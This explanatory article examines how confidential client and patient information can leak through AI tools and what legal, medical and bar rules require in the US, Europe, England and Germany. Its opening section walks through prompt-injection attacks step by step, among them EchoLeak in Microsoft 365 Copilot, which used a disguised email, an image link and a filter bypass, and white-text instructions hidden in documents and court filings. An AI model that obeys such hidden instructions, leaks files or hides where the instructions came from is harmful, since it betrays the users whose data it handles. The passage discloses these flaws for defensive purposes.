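A model cannot reliably distinguish the user's requests from requests written into a retrieved document, because both are part of the same prompt. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. If an assistant can search a firm's files, an outsider can use prompt injection to get documents sent out.

Researchers at the company Aim Security found a working example in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it got past each of Microsoft's defences:

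1. The attacker emails an employee, wording the hostile instructions as an ordinary business request to a human reader. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection lets the email through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, follows the instructions in it, and writes the confidential details into a web address belonging to the attacker.
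3. Copilot normally strips outside links from its answers, but the filter misses one way of writing them. The attacker has Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which the employee's software tries to load automatically.
4. Microsoft allows images only from approved sites. One of those is a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch any address passed to it, so the request reaches the attacker with the confidential details inside.

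The employee clicks nothing and sees at most a broken image. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer did not show where the instructions came from. If the supplier had sent such an email to the manufacturer's lawyer, the supplier could have received the figure when the lawyer next asked Copilot about the settlement.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it as 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a firm watching its own network might have seen nothing.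 OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after it was reported.

In March 2026 Oasis Security published a chain of flaws in Claude that could let an attacker take a user's past conversations without the user noticing (Sheehan and Solwa, 2026, *Prompt injection*).

PromptArmor found a flaw of this kind in vLex's Vincent AI. Its researchers hid a fake witness quotation containing web code in a document, using white text on a white background. When a user asked Vincent to list the quotations, it repeated the fake one, and the user's browser ran the code, which displayed a fake login screen. Anyone who entered a password there would have given the attacker access to the account and its client material. vLex fixed the flaw before PromptArmor published, and PromptArmor found no leak between customers.

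Parties to lawsuits have already started hiding text in documents. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) describes a Connecticut litigant who put invisible instructions into a court filing in July 2026, and two Brazilian lawyers whom a court fined about $16,000 for doing the same. They were trying to sway any AI that read the filing, not to steal anything. But an opponent willing to hide instructions for that purpose might also be willing to hide instructions that steal client material. PromptArmor advises firms not to let users upload documents from unverified sources on the internet. Litigators can follow that advice and still be exposed, because they have to read what the other side sends them.

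### How these leaks compare with memorisation

| Route | Who sees the material | How exact it is | Can anyone trace it? | Can anyone fix it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Session fault | Another user, by chance | Exact, often a fragment | Usually, from the provider's logs | Yes, with a patch |
| Shared link | Anyone who finds the page | Exact, often the whole chat | The page, but rarely its readers | The page can go; copies may stay |
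| Retrieval failure | A colleague | Exact or reworded | Yes, if the tool logs what it retrieves | Yes, by correcting permissions |
| Assistant memory | Whoever receives the lawyer's next draft | Usually a summary | Often, from the saved notes | Yes, by deleting them or separating matters |
| Shared cache | Someone who guesses the text | Yes or no to an exact guess | Hardly ever | Yes, with separate caches |
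| Hidden instructions | The attacker | Can be exact | Sometimes | Each flaw, but not the underlying weakness |
| Memorisation | Anyone who can query the model | From exact to badly garbled | Rarely | Only partly, short of retraining |

Software faults are easier to investigate than memorisation because they leave records. OpenAI could work out which subscribers its 2023 fault had affected, and a firm whose retrieval tool logs every passage it uses can check whether the memo went into the wrong lawyer's prompt. There is no comparable record of which training document produced a chatbot's answer.

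A fix can also come too late to protect a settlement negotiation. Filevine fixed its flaw less than four weeks after the first report, and Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, but a negotiation could end sooner than either. For the memo, I would worry most about the retrieval tool, because a gap in the ethical wall gives the figure to a lawyer on the other side who has just asked for it, while a session fault shows it to a random stranger. The discharge letter is in more danger from a shared link, because the patient's employer could find an archived copy ten years later by searching for the patient's name.

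## What do lawyers' professional bodies require?

Before pasting the settlement memo into a chatbot, the manufacturer's lawyer must check whether the profession's rules allow it. The ABA's ethics committee issued the best-known American guidance, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024, and lawyers still rely on it. ABA opinions can persuade state bars and courts but do not bind them, as Mondaq's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes.

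### Weighing the risk

The committee starts from Rule 1.6, the ABA's confidentiality rule. Before entering information about a client's case into an AI tool, a lawyer has to weigh four factors:

- how likely it is that someone will disclose the information or get access to it without permission
- how sensitive the information is
- how difficult safeguards would be to put in place
- how far those safeguards would interfere with the lawyer's work for the client.

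The memo is extremely sensitive until the case settles. The likelihood of disclosure depends on the tool and the contract. Zero data retention would reduce it, but a lawyer working alone may struggle to get that. The lawyer could easily leave out the $400,000, but a negotiating plan that ignores the client's lowest figure is of little use, so the fourth factor counts against that safeguard. If the lawyer only wants ideas about how courts treat late deliveries, the prompt need not contain anything about the client, and the committee says such uses need no consent.

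Lawyers also have to consider who inside the firm might see the information. The committee was partly concerned about colleagues who would not realise that it came from a client and so would not protect it.

### When the client must agree

The committee is stricter about "self-learning" tools. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into one, because the tool might later reveal it in answer to somebody else's prompt. That person could be a stranger who uses the same tool, a colleague behind an ethical wall, or a colleague who innocently uses the information to help another client.

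To give informed consent, the client needs the lawyer's best judgment about why the tool is worth using, what kinds of information will go into it, how great the risk is, and how others could use the information against the client. The manufacturer's lawyer would have to explain that the prompt will contain the company's lowest figure, that the provider may keep it and train on it, and that a supplier who learned it would have no reason to offer more than $400,000. The lawyer would also have to explain the benefit of a chatbot's negotiating plan, and some clients will decide that it doesn't justify the risk.

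A general clause in the engagement letter, the contract a client signs when hiring a lawyer, does not satisfy the committee. At that stage the lawyer often does not know which tool would be useful or which document in the file will be the most damaging, so the client cannot judge the risk.

*Einwilligung zur Nutzung externer KI-Dienste durch den Rechtsanwalt* is a consent form from the German law firm Anwaltskanzlei Lenné. Clients tick a box to agree that their lawyer may use external AI services, for instance to analyse documents or help with drafts, and that the providers may receive information covered by professional secrecy. An American lawyer could not rely on such a general clause alone, because it does not state which facts will go to which company or how an opponent could exploit them.

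### An inconsistency in the opinion

A later section of Opinion 512, on communication with clients, states the consent rule more broadly. The committee writes that lawyers must tell clients in advance and get their consent before entering information about the case into "the GAI tool" (generative AI). It does not limit this to self-learning tools. Read literally, the sentence requires consent even for an enterprise tool that neither stores nor trains on what lawyers enter.

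The narrower reading is more convincing. The sentence refers back to the confidentiality section, which ties consent to self-learning tools, and the committee also says that in some circumstances lawyers may not need to tell clients about AI. The ABA has long let lawyers use email and outside data storage without asking each client, provided they take reasonable precautions. The broad reading would also be hard to comply with. In its *Guide on the use of generative AI by lawyers* (2025), the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) notes that translation tools, PDF readers and text editors now include generative AI, and that lawyers may not realise they are using it.

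Still, a disciplinary body could adopt the broad reading. For a document as sensitive as the memo, asking the client takes little effort and removes the doubt. Asking before every routine use of an enterprise tool would take far more work, and clients who receive so many requests would probably stop reading them.

### Does the rule on self-learning tools still make sense?

*ABA Formal Opinion 512*, a blog post by the contract-analysis software company Zuva, calls the passage on self-learning tools the opinion's "most problematic and impactful section". One problem is that the passage suggests tools learn from each prompt, which commercial chatbots do not do. The CCBE's *Technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (2026) is more accurate. It says that whether a provider later trains on a prompt depends on the provider's contract, settings and policies, and it describes memorisation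 as a rare risk alongside logs, human reviewers and security breaches.

This correction doesn't change the ABA's conclusion about consumer tools. A lawyer should still get consent before putting the memo into a personal ChatGPT account that allows training. OpenAI keeps the text and its staff or contractors may read it, which is a better reason to get consent than the risk that a future model will memorise it.

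The warning about ethical walls also still holds, although the likely cause of a breach is a retrieval tool with the wrong permissions or a chatbot's memory feature. The consent rule is too narrow for this case, because a retrieval tool can show the memo to the wrong lawyer without learning anything. A firm that asks only whether its tool is self-learning would conclude that it needs no consent. The general duty to consider who inside the firm may see the information does apply.

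A promise not to train on client data is also not enough, as the 2025 preservation order showed for ChatGPT Team. The four factors apply however the information gets out, so a careful lawyer applying them would have asked about storage as well as training.

The committee wrote that "the risks may change in ways that would alter our conclusion" as the technology develops, and it expected further opinions from itself and from state and local bars. In February 2025 Oregon's bar issued Formal Opinion 2025-205, which distinguishes open tools from closed ones by what happens to the information a lawyer enters. That is a better test than whether a tool learns, although a closed tool can still store text that a court may demand. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025, covers AI tools that record and summarise calls with clients. These tools raise the same concern because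 they can send a whole conversation to a provider before the lawyer has decided which parts are sensitive.

### How the European guidance compares

The CCBE represents national bars and law societies across Europe. Its two guides help lawyers apply their national rules but do not replace them.

In Germany, section 43e of the Federal Lawyers' Act lets lawyers give outside service providers access to clients' secrets on certain conditions. Parliament added the section in 2017 in a law that also changed the criminal provision on professional secrecy, according to the Rechtsanwaltskammer Düsseldorf's *Merkblatt zu § 43e BRAO* (2018). In December 2024 the German Federal Bar (BRAK) published guidance by Frank Remmertz, vice-president of the Munich bar, on how these rules apply to AI. The guidance only makes recommendations, according to the Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg's *BRAK* (2025),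 and lawyers must still judge each use for themselves.

Some German lawyers found BRAK's guidance on AI too negative. Freie Fachinformationen's *Ihr KI-Partner* (2025), a magazine about AI in law firms, reports that the law professor Dirk Uwer questioned at a conference whether BRAK had the authority to publish the guidance, and complained that it used the word "risk" 22 times and "opportunity" once. An association of commercial law firms has since lobbied for professional rules that would give lawyers legal certainty when they use AI in client work, according to the BWD's *Änderungen des anwaltlichen Berufsrechts* (2026).

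In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and the Law Society represents them, while the Bar Council represents barristers. The SRA relies largely on its general code of conduct, under which solicitors must keep clients' affairs confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. In 2025, when the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England built around an AI system, it checked that the firm had ways to keep client information confidential. The Law Society and the Bar Council have published more specific advice on generative AI.

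| | Does entering client information count as disclosure? | When must the client agree? | What must the contract contain? | Is removing names enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABA | It depends on the risk | Before use of a self-learning tool; on a literal reading, any tool | Enforceable confidentiality; notice of breaches and legal demands | Only if nobody is likely to recognise the client or situation |
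| CCBE | It can be a breach at once | No general rule; be open if an informed client might object | For example, confidentiality or zero data retention | Not on its list of example safeguards |
| Germany | Yes, if the provider's staff could read it | For services that directly serve a single matter | A secrecy undertaking, with a warning about criminal penalties | Yes, if nobody can trace the client |
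| England and Wales | With public tools, probably | No general rule specific to AI; the Law Society advises discussing it | No standard terms; the firm must investigate the provider | Only if what remains is no longer confidential |

### Has the lawyer already disclosed the secret?

The ABA considers how likely someone is to see the information, but German lawyers start from a stricter definition of disclosure. According to Arconada Valbuena (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Kanzleialltag*, even a theoretical possibility of the provider's employees seeing identifiable client information counts as disclosure, which is unlawful without a secrecy agreement. By that definition, entering such information into nearly any hosted chatbot is disclosure, even if no employee ever reads it.

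Section 43e eases the effect of the strict definition on German lawyers by permitting disclosure to a provider that has accepted the required terms. A German lawyer can therefore check the contract instead of estimating the probability of a leak. An American lawyer has more freedom but less certainty, because a disciplinary committee may later weigh the four factors differently. Baker McKenzie adds that, under the German guidance, entering information into a generative AI tool would most likely count as giving it to a third party, which matters for privilege as well as for the duty of confidentiality.

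The CCBE warns that lawyers may breach professional or data-protection rules as soon as they enter client information into a language model. It tells them not to enter any client data without appropriate safeguards, whether or not the data seem sensitive. It also notes that the provider may not know the text is confidential and may treat it like any other data.

The Bar Council tells barristers to be extremely careful not to share privileged, confidential or personal information with a language model. It says this is likely to breach their duty of confidentiality, partly because the provider is likely to use the information to generate future answers, which other users could see. That reasoning has the same weakness as the ABA's, and it applies far better to consumer tools than to enterprise ones. The Law Society makes a more useful distinction. It tells solicitors not to enter confidential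 data if they are only users of the vendor's product, but allows for more bespoke arrangements once the firm has examined how the vendor manages data.

### When should the client hear about it?

The CCBE tells lawyers to be open with a client about using a language model if they can reasonably assume that an informed client would object, set conditions or have reservations. Whether this applies depends on the client and the task, not on the type of tool. A manufacturer in a negotiation might well object to its lawyer sending its lowest figure to a provider, and might not care if the same provider corrected the grammar in a letter the supplier has already received. But the lawyer has to guess the client's views, and a lawyer who wants to use the tool may guess optimistically.

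German lawyers have no explicit duty to tell clients that they use AI, though a particular case may call for openness, according to Freie Fachinformationen's account of the conference. Section 43e does require the client's consent before a lawyer gives client secrets to a provider whose service directly serves a single matter, such as a translator hired for one trial. This requirement doesn't seem to cover a chatbot subscription for the whole office, but it would probably cover an AI company hired to analyse the evidence in one large lawsuit.

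So the same firm could need consent in Oregon because of what a tool does with information, and in Germany because of how the firm bought the tool. An international firm would find it simplest to ask for consent whenever either rule requires it. The CCBE reports that some clients demand that their lawyers use AI and others forbid it. An American lawyer must answer truthfully if a client asks about the use of AI, and must follow any restriction in the client's instructions to outside lawyers, even where Opinion 512 would not otherwise require disclosure.

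### What to ask the vendor

The ABA expects lawyers to read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or to consult someone who has. Drawing on its earlier opinions about cloud storage and outsourcing, the committee tells them to find out:

- whether the tool's settings protect confidentiality, and whether the lawyer can enforce the vendor's promises
- whether the vendor will tell the lawyer about a breach or a legal demand for client information
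- how reliable and secure the service is, and how far the vendor limits its own liability
- whether the vendor keeps the information, including after the contract ends, or claims any rights over it.

The committee also recommends checking a vendor's references, its hiring practices, how it screens for conflicts between customers, and whether a court could hear a claim against it.

The CCBE's technical guide lists more specific questions, including which of the provider's staff can see the data and when, how long backups survive after the user deletes a file, where the servers are, and which countries' laws apply. Another is whether the provider's acceptable-use rules would cause trouble in a criminal or human rights case, since a defence lawyer's file may describe violence or abuse and trigger the provider's safety checks. The guide also notes that the company selling a legal tool may not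 be the one running the model, in which case the lawyer has to investigate both.

Germany prescribes more of the contract's terms. Under section 43e, the lawyer must choose the provider carefully and bind it to secrecy in text form, which can be electronic. The contract must warn the provider that a breach can be a crime, limit its access to secrets to what the work requires, and state whether it may use subcontractors. A provider allowed to use subcontractors must bind them to secrecy too. If the service is performed abroad, the other country's protection of secrets must be comparable to Germany's, unless the secrets do not need that protection. According to Freie Fachinformationen, BRAK's guidance also recommends providers with servers in the EU. Arconada Valbuena notes that the GDPR requires a separate data-processing agreement.

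Thielen (2026), in *Geheimnisschutzrechtliche Grenzen und datenschutzrechtliche Implikationen des Cloud Computing in der anwaltlichen Praxis*, stresses that cloud services have become almost unavoidable in legal practice. This limits lawyers' bargaining power. The CCBE reports that large providers often refuse to promise immediate notice of a search or seizure, or promise it only in restricted form, and that they usually show certificates to customers who ask for an audit. Smaller providers are more willing to negotiate. Whatever the contract says, a court may order the provider to hand over data and forbid it to tell the customer. The CCBE therefore advises lawyers to consider both what a provider promises and how likely they are to be able to enforce it.

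For a small firm, many of these checks amount to deciding which standard contract to accept. The firm can still turn off training, choose the shortest available storage period, and refuse a tool whose terms let the provider's staff read client material for product development. If the remaining terms don't protect the memo well enough, the firm can keep the memo out of the tool and use the tool for less sensitive work.

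### Removing the client's name

When a provider will not sign a secrecy agreement, as with free public chatbots, BRAK's guidance still lets German lawyers enter information if they first make it impossible to trace the client. Freie Fachinformationen summarises this as full anonymisation. Arconada Valbuena also allows pseudonymisation, in which the lawyer replaces names with codes and keeps the key, as long as nobody can draw conclusions about the client from what is left.

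That condition is hard to meet with the memo. Even with the names removed, it describes a small manufacturer that wants $900,000 for late deliveries and will accept $400,000. A stranger could not identify the company, but the supplier would recognise the case at once. Changing the sums may not hide the settlement figure from the supplier. If the lawyer multiplies both sums by 0.7, the prompt contains $630,000 and $280,000. The supplier knows that the real demand is $900,000, so it can work out the multiplier and then the $400,000.

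The ABA's comments on Rule 1.6 let lawyers discuss a case as a hypothetical if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener will be able to identify the client or the situation. Lawyers have long relied on this when asking colleagues for advice. The listener is normally one known person, whereas text on a provider's server may later reach someone who knows the case. The manufacturer's lawyer would be safest asking how a claimant with a strong case but little cash should plan its concessions, without giving any figures. The answer would be less tailored but could still be useful.

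California's state bar seems to require more. The Mondaq article by the law firm Katten quotes the bar's guidance that a lawyer must not enter confidential information into a tool without adequate protection, and "must anonymize client information". Read literally, this means lawyers must remove identifying details even when the tool is secure. That would make many ordinary tasks awkward, such as checking a contract in which the parties' names and addresses matter. It would be more workable to read the guidance as requiring anonymisation only when the tool itself does not protect clients, which is close to the German position, but the quoted sentence does not contain that limit.

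### Running the model in the office

The CCBE considers running a model on the firm's own hardware the most secure option for confidentiality, because the text never leaves the lawyer's control. In some countries a law office also has special protection against search warrants, such as a requirement that a bar representative be present at the search. The firm may lose that protection if it moves the machine to a rented data centre. A cheaper option is to run an openly available model on rented cloud servers. The firm then chooses the model and can hold the encryption keys, but it has to trust the company that owns the servers.

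The technical guide gives approximate prices from September 2025, excluding tax and labour. An ordinary office computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can run a model with 14 billion parameters at about 2.5 tokens a second, which is too slow for conversation. A dedicated machine for about €2,000 can comfortably run text models with 20 to 40 billion parameters. A graphics processor for about €8,000 can run either the 14-billion-parameter model at 114 tokens a second or OpenAI's much larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B. A €20,000 system would let several lawyers share that larger model. Matching the speed at which commercial providers run the most capable models would cost about €6 million, plus €50,000 a month for electricity.

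Memory prices rose sharply in late 2025, so these figures are only a rough guide. They still show that a small firm can afford to run a model in its own office for drafting and summarising, so the memo stays there, if it accepts a weaker model and has someone competent to secure the machine. A firm without that person may be safer with a well-run enterprise service, because an office server that nobody updates is easy to hack.

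Running a model locally doesn't solve the problem of ethical walls within a firm. The CCBE gives the example of a firm that now represents a client against a company it advised years ago. If the company's old files are still on the system, the AI may use them against the former client, even though no other firm has access. The firm would have to exclude those files from the tool's searches before anyone began work on the new case.

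## How do the rules differ for doctors and other professions, and where breach is a crime?

Different rules apply to a psychiatrist who wants a chatbot to tidy up a discharge letter. In the United States, the psychiatrist mainly needs the right contract with the provider. In England, the patient must also know about the tool and can refuse its use. In Germany, a psychiatrist who reveals the letter without authority commits a crime, and so does an employee of the provider who passes it on.

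### The contract that HIPAA requires

Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a hospital generally doesn't need patients' permission to give their records to an outside company that works for it, provided the company has signed a particular kind of contract. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, calls such a company a business associate. Its *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) defines the term as a person or company outside the hospital's workforce whose work for the hospital involves access to protected health information. Subcontractors count too. If the psychiatrist uses a dictation app that sends its text to OpenAI, the app's maker and OpenAI are both business associates, and each needs a contract with the party that hired it.

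*AI Chatbots and HIPAA*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Hart, explains that a clinician who pastes patient information into a vendor's AI tool discloses it to the vendor, even for a task as routine as writing a chart note. A personal ChatGPT account comes without a HIPAA contract, so a psychiatrist who pastes the letter into one breaks the rules even if the letter never leaks.

The contract must set out what the provider may do with the records. According to Lathrop GPM's *Business Associate Agreement Checklist* (2024), the contract generally cannot allow anything the hospital could not lawfully do. HHS's *Business Associate Contracts* adds that the provider must open its relevant books and records to the department, and must help when patients ask to correct their records or find out who has received them. According to Cohen Healthcare Law's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Under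 HIPAA Omnibus Rule for HIPAA Compliance*, the provider must also hold its subcontractors to the same limits, and the hospital must be able to end the contract if the provider breaks an important term.

HIPAA gives patients some protection that clients of American lawyers lack. A model provider that mishandles the settlement memo usually answers only to the law firm that signed its contract. One that misuses patient records also answers to the government, which can impose civil penalties and in some cases bring criminal charges.

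The hospital stays liable as well. Fisher Phillips' *How Healthcare Organizations Must Vet AI Vendors That Overstate Their Compliance* warns that a vendor's security certificates do not prove that it complies with HIPAA. It adds that AI tools frequently keep prompts, answers and logs in places and for periods that conflict with the contract. So a hospital has to check the exceptions to a provider's deletion promises as carefully as a law firm does.

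### Training on patient records

When a provider fine-tunes a model on a hospital's discharge letters for the hospital's own doctors to use, the contract can describe that as a service to the hospital. Training a model on those letters for the provider's other customers is much harder to justify. The hospital could not normally hand over records for that purpose without the patients' permission, so the contract cannot allow that use either.

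Lathrop GPM mentions two exceptions, one for the provider's own management and administration and one for data aggregation, which means combining several hospitals' records to analyse their operations. The general limit would prevent very little if improving a product counted as managing the business, as a provider might argue.

It is easier for the provider to de-identify the records first, because HIPAA does not protect properly de-identified information. HHS's sample contract, in a copy from the compliance company Medcurity, advises the parties to specify whether the provider may do this. Real contracts differ. Law Insider's *Common use of De-Identified Data Clause in Contracts* quotes a clause, found in seven contracts, that forbids it unless the service agreement provides otherwise. Law Insider's *Common use of De-Identification Clause in Contracts* quotes another, found in four, that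 lets the provider de-identify "any and all" of the hospital's protected information. This second clause cites the wrong title of the federal regulations, so people may be copying it without reading it closely. A hospital that signs it may be letting the provider train on de-identified copies of every letter its psychiatrists write, even though the clause never mentions AI.

The law allows two methods of de-identification. In expert determination, someone with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of anyone identifying the patient is very small, and documents the reasons. In safe harbor, the hospital removes eighteen listed kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. The list includes names, dates more exact than a year, and most places smaller than a state, and it applies to identifiers of the patient's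 relatives too.

Safe harbor would remove the patient's name, the sister's name, the town and the exact date of the suicide attempt from the discharge letter. The sister's drinking, the diagnosis, the medication and the manner of the attempt would stay, as many of the sensitive details did in the Yale study. If the psychiatrist knows that the local newspaper reported the attempt, the letter may fail the condition about actual knowledge. That condition offers little protection when software removes identifiers from thousands of letters that nobody reads.

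HIPAA also has a looser category, the limited data set, which can keep dates and towns. According to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a hospital can give one to a business associate for the hospital's own health care operations under a data use agreement, without a full business associate contract. These records remain protected, so the associate is not free to reuse them for its own products.

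### In England, the patient can refuse

The most detailed English guidance concerns ambient scribes, tools that record a consultation and draft notes or letters from it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says clinicians do not need explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care. They can rely on implied consent, as they do when they write to the patient's family doctor. But patients cannot imply consent to something they don't know about, and few would expect an AI tool to be recording them, so clinicians have to tell them at the start of the session.

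Patients can then refuse the use of an ambient scribe, a right that Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) presents as central to the guidance. A hospital with compelling legitimate grounds can override a patient's objection under data-protection law, but not under the common-law duty of confidentiality, so the clinician must take notes some other way. If the clinician has already made a recording with implied consent, a later refusal does not undo it, but the patient can still object to further storage.

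NHS England suggests telling patients that an AI scribe's recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. Hospitals may keep recordings longer to monitor the tool's accuracy, and they must pause deletion if a patient asks for a copy. They should also make sure that the supplier uses patient data only for the individual's care. The guidance does not cover training new AI products, which has different requirements, so a hospital cannot treat a patient's failure to object to a scribe as permission to train on the conversation.

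Clinicians may decide that an AI scribe is inappropriate in a highly sensitive conversation. A psychiatrist asking about a suicide attempt would have good reason to switch it off, since a patient worried about being recorded may leave out something important.

NHS England says a hospital will very probably need to complete a data protection impact assessment before buying a scribe. Individual doctors are badly placed to do this sort of work. The NHS has warned that many of the suppliers approaching it had not met its standards, according to Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software*. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, asked for help in choosing safe products because doctors lack the technical knowledge. The association has nevertheless advised family doctors to assess a scribe's clinical safety and data protection before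 using it. In January 2026 NHS England opened a registry of suppliers, which should save small practices some of that work.

### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

American patients have started to sue over the same kind of tool. Jose Saucedo had an appointment at Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, in July 2025. He says he learned only from reading his medical notes that an AI tool had recorded it. His proposed class action, filed in state court on 26 November 2025, alleges that Sharp recorded patients without telling them. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports a further allegation that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent.

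Sharp had begun using the tool, made by the Pittsburgh company Abridge, that April. According to *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a summary by the software vendor Glacis, the clinic allegedly apologised to Saucedo but told him that the audio would stay on Abridge's servers for about 30 days and that the clinic could not remove it sooner. In that time, a court could order the audio to be preserved, as happened with deleted ChatGPT conversations in 2025.

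Saucedo wants damages, a correction to his records and a proper consent process, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. The complaint cites a California law that allows $5,000 per violation, ArcaMax reports. If a class of 100,000 patients each proved one violation, the total would be $500 million. Sharp said patient safety and privacy were its top priorities and that it could not comment on pending litigation. The case was still at the complaint stage when these reports appeared, so the claims had not been tested in court.

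A hospital whose contract with Abridge fully complies with HIPAA could still lose a case like this. HIPAA governs what the hospital does with the information, but California generally also requires everyone in a clinical conversation to agree before anyone records it. According to TechTarget, patients filed a similar suit in federal court on 8 April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian health groups that use Abridge.

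### Section 203 of the German Criminal Code

In Germany, a professional who reveals a patient's or client's secret without authority can go to prison for up to a year. The maximum is two years if the offender does it for money or to harm someone. Section 203, in the English translation on the legal database juris, binds professions including doctors, pharmacists, psychologists, lawyers, notaries, auditors, tax consultants and state-recognised social workers. The offence also covers disclosure after the patient's death, so a letter about a patient's suicide attempt would still be protected after the patient died.

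Thielen explains that the offence requires intent, which in German law includes foreseeing a possible disclosure and accepting it. Carelessness is not enough for a conviction, but a psychiatrist who knows that a chatbot sends text to an outside company would struggle to deny having foreseen a possible disclosure.

Prosecutors can act only if the victim asks them to or, if the victim has died, certain relatives or heirs do. A patient who never learns that the letter went into a chatbot will not ask, so the threat of prison is probably weaker than it sounds, though a professional body can still take action.

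A 2017 reform allows professionals to reveal secrets to outsiders who take part in their work, as far as using the outsiders' services requires it. The government's explanation of the bill, published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives examples. A telephone service inevitably learns who a doctor's patients are. A typing service learns more about them, and an IT technician can see whatever is on the system. But a lawyer who tells the technician that a mutual acquaintance rang yesterday about a criminal case still commits an offence, because the technician can do the job without knowing that.

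So the psychiatrist has to prove only that the chatbot needed the information, not that using a chatbot was the only way to improve the letter. A chatbot can correct the grammar without the patient's name, so leaving the name in is hard to justify even if the provider has signed every necessary document. Letting the provider train on the letter is even harder to justify, because training does nothing to improve the letter.

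The reform also extended the offence to the outsiders, so a provider's employee who reveals the secret without authority faces the same penalty as the psychiatrist. The psychiatrist is then also guilty unless he or she had taken care to have the outsider bound to secrecy. On this wording, failing to get a secrecy undertaking is a crime only once the outsider reveals something. Lawyers, however, must get the undertaking in advance under section 43e of the Federal Lawyers' Act. The reform gave tax advisers and auditors similar professional rules, but not doctors, whose professional conduct is largely a matter for the German states.

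An expert opinion submitted to the Bundestag, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuregelung des Schutzes von Geheimnissen* (2017), called the reform's proposed changes too far-reaching, imprecise and impractical. The word "necessary" is imprecise when applied to a chatbot, since almost any detail in a document might improve the answer a little.

### If nobody reads the prompt

Most prompts pass through a provider's computers without any person seeing them. German lawyers disagree about whether the professional has then disclosed anything.

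The government's explanation of the 2017 reform takes the strict view that giving someone the chance to learn a secret counts as disclosing it. Thielen agrees, and reports that most writers on lawyers' professional rules do too. This view is easier for a court to apply, because a patient can show that a letter reached a provider's servers but could rarely prove that an employee opened it. It also protects the patient before any harm occurs.

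Henssler and Kleine-Cosack, two commentators on lawyers' professional rules, hold that a secret is revealed only if somebody actually learns it. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of revealing a secret. It also avoids punishing a professional for a risk that never materialised, which is important when the penalty can be prison.

The first view fits the statute better. Parliament created a special permission for using outside services, including IT companies whose staff may never look at the files. If handing over files that nobody reads did not count as disclosure, much of that permission would be pointless. The disagreement still matters to a psychiatrist who used a personal account and meets none of the permission's conditions, who on the narrower view might escape conviction if nobody at the provider had read the letter.

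US regulators also disregard whether anyone reads the data. Under HHS guidance, a cloud company becomes a business associate when it stores or processes patient data for a hospital, according to Mintz's *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* (2016). Bricker's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services* reports that this applies even if the company holds only encrypted data and has no key. HHS does not exempt these "no-view" services but applies the requirements to them flexibly, according to Healthcare Innovation's *OCR Offers Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*.

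German law is more lenient about encrypted storage. Thielen thinks encryption can prevent disclosure altogether if the company cannot read the files or the names of the files and folders. A folder named after a client reveals that the person is a client, even if every document in it is unreadable. But an ordinary chatbot needs readable text, and Thielen describes techniques for computing on encrypted data as far from widespread use.

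A German professional can also ask for consent. Thielen doubts that clients give implied consent to most cloud services, because they seldom know which companies could see their information. A general clause on a form will usually not be enough for express consent either, as under the ABA's opinion, because the client needs to know the risks and which companies could see what information. NHS England's approach addresses part of this problem by having the clinician tell the patient about the tool in person, though its suggested script does not name the supplier.

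### France, and the other German professions

French law also makes breach of professional secrecy a crime, and Baker McKenzie describes a much stricter position on AI for French lawyers than for German ones. Secrecy protects what a lawyer types into an AI tool only if the lawyer or firm has exclusive control of the platform, nobody else can see or reuse the data, and the lawyer is using the tool for advice or defence. Most publicly available tools, especially cloud services, don't meet these conditions, and using one may be a breach. Even anonymised text can be risky if the platform might store it.

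If Baker McKenzie's account is right, a French lawyer would probably have to run the model in the office. The French national bar council may be less strict in practice. It published guidance on evaluating AI vendors in September 2024 and a guide to selecting AI tools in June 2025. Both would be much less useful if lawyers could only use systems they controlled.

Section 203 also binds German psychotherapists, whose profession requires state-regulated training. It binds marriage and addiction counsellors only if they work for a recognised agency, and it generally does not protect a client who confides in a private life coach. The section covers business secrets as well as personal ones, so an auditor who pastes a company's unpublished results into a personal chatbot account could also commit this offence.

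### The discharge letter in three countries

| | Personal chatbot account | Hospital tool with a suitable contract | The patient's role | Letter without the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Breaches HIPAA | Allowed | HIPAA requires no consent | Outside HIPAA only if it meets the de-identification standard |
| England | Probably breaches confidentiality | Probably allowed for the patient's own care | Should know about the tool; can refuse | Still confidential if someone could recognise the patient |
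| Germany | May be a crime | Allowed as far as the tool needs the details | No consent needed if the other conditions hold | No disclosure if nobody can trace the patient |

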